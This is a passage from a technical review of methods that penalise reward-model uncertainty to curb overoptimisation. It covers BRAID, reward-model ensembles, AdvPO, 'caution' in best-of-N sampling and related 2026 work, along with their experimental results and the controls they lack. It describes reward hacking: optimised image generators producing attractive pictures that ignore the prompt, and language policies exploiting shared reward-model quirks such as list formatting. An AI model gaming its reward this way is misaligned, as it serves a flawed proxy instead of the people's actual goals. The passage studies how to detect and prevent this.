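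The bootstrap version's penalty is useful but far from an uncertainty oracle. The lowest of its three heads' scores is a lower bound on the true reward only if at least one head does not overestimate that reward. If the heads' errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all three heads would overestimate the reward for one input in eight. Among 1,000 candidates, about 125 would have a "lower bound" above their true reward, and an optimiser favours those candidates. Errors shared by the heads would make this worse.

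The stand-in for the true reward also has to extrapolate. Its training data included some of the top sequences, but not the new ones that the optimiser proposed, and nobody synthesised those. If the stand-in and the reward model both overrate the same unusual sequence, that sequence counts as a success.

For images, the reward model was a small network trained on 255,490 photographs. Its labels came from the same aesthetic predictor that SEIKO used, and that predictor gives high scores to attractive pictures whether or not they show what the user asked for. In the evaluation, a vision-language model therefore checked every image, and an image without the requested object got a reward of zero. The unpenalised baseline failed abruptly:

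| Model | Images without the requested object | Mean reward | Mean reward of the other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0 of 400 | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 0 of 400 | 6.23 | 6.23 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0 of 400 | 6.87 | 6.87 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 50 of 400 | 6.48 | 7.41 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 389 of 400 | 0.20 | 7.3 |

The last column follows from the others. The few images that still showed the right object at checkpoint 4 scored better than such images did at checkpoint 2, so the whole fall in mean reward came from images that did not match the prompt.

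BRAID outperformed this baseline, but its penalty cannot have bounded the error that caused the collapse, because the reward model receives only the image and not the prompt. An excellent picture of a dog gets the same score and the same uncertainty whether the user asked for a dog or a cat, while its true reward might be 7 for the dog request and 0 for the cat request. By the two-reward argument, an uncertainty estimate valid for both requests would have to be at least 3.5 for this picture, and similarly large for every other attractive picture. BRAID more plausibly did better because the images that didn't match their prompts were also unlike the rated photographs, so a penalty on unfamiliar images happened to discourage them.

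### Ensembles against overoptimisation in language models

In the 2023 paper *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the language-model experiment of Gao and colleagues, which used a gold reward model, but with an ensemble of reward models as the proxy. They optimised either the lowest score in the ensemble or the mean score minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-N sampling, these rules nearly eliminated overoptimisation and raised performance by up to 70 per cent, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, the rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it altogether also required a small KL penalty.

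In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a more guarded conclusion. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and did better still when their members were pretrained from different random seeds rather than differing only in fine-tuning. But some forms of reward hacking persisted with every ensemble, because all the members made similar errors. For example, policies trained to be helpful increasingly wrote their answers as lists.

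Penalising disagreement thus removes the gains an optimiser gets from errors specific to one member, which were a large part of the problem in the first experiment, but it leaves the errors that members share.

### AdvPO and the worst plausible reward

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, replaced the ensemble with an elliptical estimate from the reward model's last layer. Like the method of Zhu and colleagues, theirs, AdvPO, does not penalise responses one at a time but optimises the policy against the least favourable last-layer weights within a distance b of the fitted ones. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of some reference responses, such as answers that people have approved. The worst weights then lower the policy's estimated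 advantage over the references by exactly

b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where M records how much data there are in each direction of feature space. This penalty never exceeds the average of the penalties on individual responses measured from the same reference, because errors can again cancel.

Zhang and colleagues justify the estimate with a theorem for infinitely wide networks. It bounds the reward error by b√(eᵀM⁻¹e) plus a constant, where e is the response's feature vector. They drop the constant because it doesn't affect comparisons between responses. That is reasonable for ranking, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the remaining term alone bounds the error.

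Another difficulty is that M sums over the features of both responses in every comparison, while the bound of Zhu and colleagues uses the differences between them. If both answers in every rated pair are confident in tone, the data contain no information about how much confidence is worth, but the uncertainty computed from M is still low for confidence. For example, after a hundred comparisons of the responses (1, 1) and (1, 0) with λ = 1, this formula gives (1, 0) an uncertainty of 0.10. The formula based on differences gives 1.00, the same as before any comparisons.

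In one set of experiments, a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The proxy and the policy each had 7 billion parameters. The data were Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies (HH) and a set of Reddit summaries (TL;DR). During ordinary PPO training, the elliptical uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, particularly on the summaries, and adding two more members did not help. This test is more relevant than one on fixed responses because the optimiser produced the outputs. However, the gap and the policy's distance from its starting point both tend to grow during training, so a measure of that distance might have tracked the gap too.

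When Zhang and colleagues trained with AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high, while under PPO it eventually fell. AdvPO's policy also remained at a small KL divergence from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the policy staying where the reward model is reliable. That may be right, but we would expect the same result if the penalty mainly slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point.

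They then trained reward models on the human preferences themselves and compared the resulting policies in pairs. They used human labelling alongside GPT-4 because GPT-4's judgements depended on the order of the answers. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Comparison | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptical penalty on each response v. PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
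| AdvPO v. PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO v. PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO v. AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |
| AdvPO v. elliptical penalty on each response | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| AdvPO v. penalty from a three-member ensemble | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |

The third row is the most informative because both methods use the reference responses and only AdvPO uses uncertainty. On summaries, AdvPO leads plain PPO by 57 percentage points but leads the other method in this row by only 16. AdvPO without reference responses also loses to full AdvPO by 57 points. Most of the gain on summaries therefore seems to come from the references.

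This is odd, since subtracting a fixed reference's score from the score of every response to a prompt does not change which policy is best. The references may have made PPO's training more stable instead. In AdvPO they also determine g, so they change the penalty.

The remaining lead is also uncertain. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5 for HH and of 1 for TL;DR, which suggests about 200 and 100 comparisons respectively. If so, neither lead in the third row is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level alone, although the two combined are. The evidence favours some benefit from the uncertainty estimate, but much less than the comparison with plain PPO suggests.

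### Caution in best-of-N sampling

In their paper on "caution", Yu and colleagues penalise prediction error. Their estimate u is like the error against a random network, except that the predictor learns to imitate the reward model's internal features on typical responses. This reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for visiting states where its predictions fail.

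The policy was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). The true reward was whether the answer was correct, so no learned judge stood in for it. They increased N up to 512 and recorded the accuracy of the selected answers, in per cent:

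| Selection rule | GSM8K, peak → N = 512 | MATH-500, peak → N = 512 | BBH-Hard, peak → N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Highest score minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Lowest penalty, score ignored | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Penalising the score helped on all three benchmarks, including the two the predictor was not trained on. The method in the last row complicates this result, because it ignores the reward model's score and picks the most familiar-looking answer. It recovers nearly all of the improvement on GSM8K and beats the penalised score on the two harder benchmarks. On BBH-Hard at N = 512, it is correct twice as often as the penalised score.

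A valid bound on the reward error would not produce this pattern by itself. The natural explanation is that typical answers are more often correct than unusual ones, which makes u a useful score on its own. On the harder problems, the reward model's score was bad enough that adding it to u made the selection worse. Yu and colleagues similarly attribute the result to the reward model's spurious preferences on unfamiliar problems. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first of 1,000 even though it ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

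Yu and colleagues sampled the typical responses in u's training data from the policy itself, as a substitute for the reward model's training distribution. So u measures distance from what the policy usually writes. It would be low for a style that the policy uses constantly, even if no annotator ever rated it. It detects departures from p_pre, while an uncertainty oracle has to reflect the coverage of p_off.

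The penalty's benefit depends on which features the predictor imitates. At N = 512 on GSM8K, the best accuracy was 81.0 per cent with the reward model's features, 74.9 with a random network's and 71.2 with no penalty. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the small ones but selected slightly worse answers. They also predicted unusual responses well, which lowered u without reducing the reward model's errors.

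Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a linear setting under strong assumptions, caution's advantage over best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √log N. The theorem supports caution in principle but does not explain why the penalty alone did best on the harder benchmarks.

### Two other approaches from 2026

SignCert-PO (2026) tests whether a small change to the reward model could make a policy update discourage a response it would otherwise encourage. For a linear reward, the test compares the response's estimated advantage over the average with the most that any permitted change to the weights could move that estimate. If the estimated advantage is 0.3 and the changes can move it by at most 0.2, the direction of the update is safe. If they can move it by 0.4, it is not. This requires less than a bound on the reward, because the size of the advantage can be badly wrong as long as its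 sign is right.

The weakness of this kind of test is that it protects only against reward functions close to the fitted one, and the true reward may not be among them. For example, the protein reward model has no feature for the harmful third mutation, and no change to its existing weights, however large, would add one.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a case in which conservative offline training made later reward hacking worse. The regret guarantee for pessimistic optimisation does not rule this out, because it applies only to the policy that maximises r̂ − ĝ on the fixed dataset, and further optimisation can change that policy arbitrarily. Developers therefore cannot rely on conservative training to prevent reward hacking if they later optimise the policy freely.

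### How the penalty weight was set

In the theory, the failure probability δ and the assumptions about the reward determine the size of the penalty. None of the experiments on penalties set the size this way.

Uehara and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for BRAID's elliptical penalty on DNA and RNA. Each method had 2,400 evaluations with the stand-in for the true reward. The unpenalised baseline used 120 at each of 20 stages of training to decide when to stop. The elliptical penalty used 40 at each stage for each of the three weights, and 0.1 came out best. Uehara and colleagues describe such limited online interaction as common practice in offline reinforcement learning. The equal budgets make the comparison fair, and BRAID's advantage is more impressive because the baseline could stop early. But a laboratory with only fixed data couldn't choose a weight this way.

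The same 2,400 evaluations could instead have been used to test the assumption. They were enough to run eight of the 299-draw tests described earlier on the outputs of optimised policies.

A weight can perform well without making the estimate even approximately valid. The earlier candidates A, B and C have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and uncertainties of 0.65, 0.10 and 0.05. If we multiply all the uncertainties by a weight w, the optimiser picks the best candidate, B, for every w between 0.37 and 1.99. But the bound is valid only when w is at least about 0.93, because A's error is 0.6. Tuning w on the true reward of the chosen candidate therefore cannot distinguish w = 0.4 from w = 1, although a new candidate with the same kind of error as A but a higher score could reveal the difference.

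Caution's results show this sensitivity. Yu and colleagues put the score and the penalty on the same scale and varied the share of the penalty from 0, which uses only the score, to 1, which uses only the penalty. On GSM8K they found:

| Share of the penalty | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
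| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Yu and colleagues call the method relatively robust to the choice of penalty weight, which is true for weights between 0.6 and 1. At 0.4, accuracy peaks higher than it does without the penalty, but it still falls by more than four points as N grows. Someone who tuned the weight at a small N could therefore choose a value that fails under stronger optimisation, whereas a valid bound would need no retuning for a larger N.

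### Controls that separate the explanations

Giving both methods the same KL coefficient, as in BRAID, shows that the KL penalty alone does not account for the gain. However, the uncertainty penalty could still be helping only by keeping the policy closer to p_pre. Suppose ĝ were half of r̂ at every output. The optimal policy would then be proportional to p_pre·exp(r̂/(2α)), the same policy that doubling the KL coefficient would give without an uncertainty estimate. A fair test would tune α for the unpenalised method as carefully as the penalty weight, or compare the two methods at equal KL divergence. If the penalised policy still has the higher true reward, the penalty must be shifting probability towards better outputs as well as limiting how far the policy moves from p_pre.

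| Control | Explanation it tests | Study that reports it |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, same KL coefficient | The KL penalty does all the work | BRAID |
| Reference responses without uncertainty | The references do all the work | AdvPO |
| Penalty without the score | Familiar outputs are simply better | Caution |
| Penalty from a random network | Any measure of novelty would do | Caution |
| True reward compared at equal KL divergence | The penalty is only a brake | AdvPO, in part |
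| Violations counted on optimised outputs | The estimate bounds no errors | None in its main results |

AdvPO's entry is partial because, although Zhang and colleagues plot the gold reward against KL divergence, the penalised policy covers only the low end of the KL range. Almost any of these experiments could add a control that shuffles the penalties among the candidates for each prompt. The penalties would keep their sizes but lose their connection to particular outputs, so any remaining benefit could not come from ranking risks correctly.

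These controls can show that an estimate ranks risky outputs usefully, but not that it bounds the error. Caution's comparison with the random network is decent evidence of useful ranking. Testing for a bound requires comparing penalised scores with true rewards on the same scale. Caution's true reward is 0 or 1 and its scores are standardised, so the question of whether its penalty exceeds the reward error has no definite answer until someone converts the scores into probabilities of a correct answer.

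Where the scales match, as they do for DNA and RNA in BRAID, a simple first check of the bound is to compare the average penalised score with the average true reward. If r̂ − ĝ never exceeds the true reward, its average over the optimised policy's outputs cannot exceed their average true reward. Experimenters already record the quantities needed for both averages. An average penalised score above the average true reward, by more than sampling error, would prove that the bound fails on some of the outputs the optimiser chose. An average penalised score below the average true reward would be weaker evidence that the bound holds, because a few large violations can be offset by many outputs whose penalised scores are below their true rewards.
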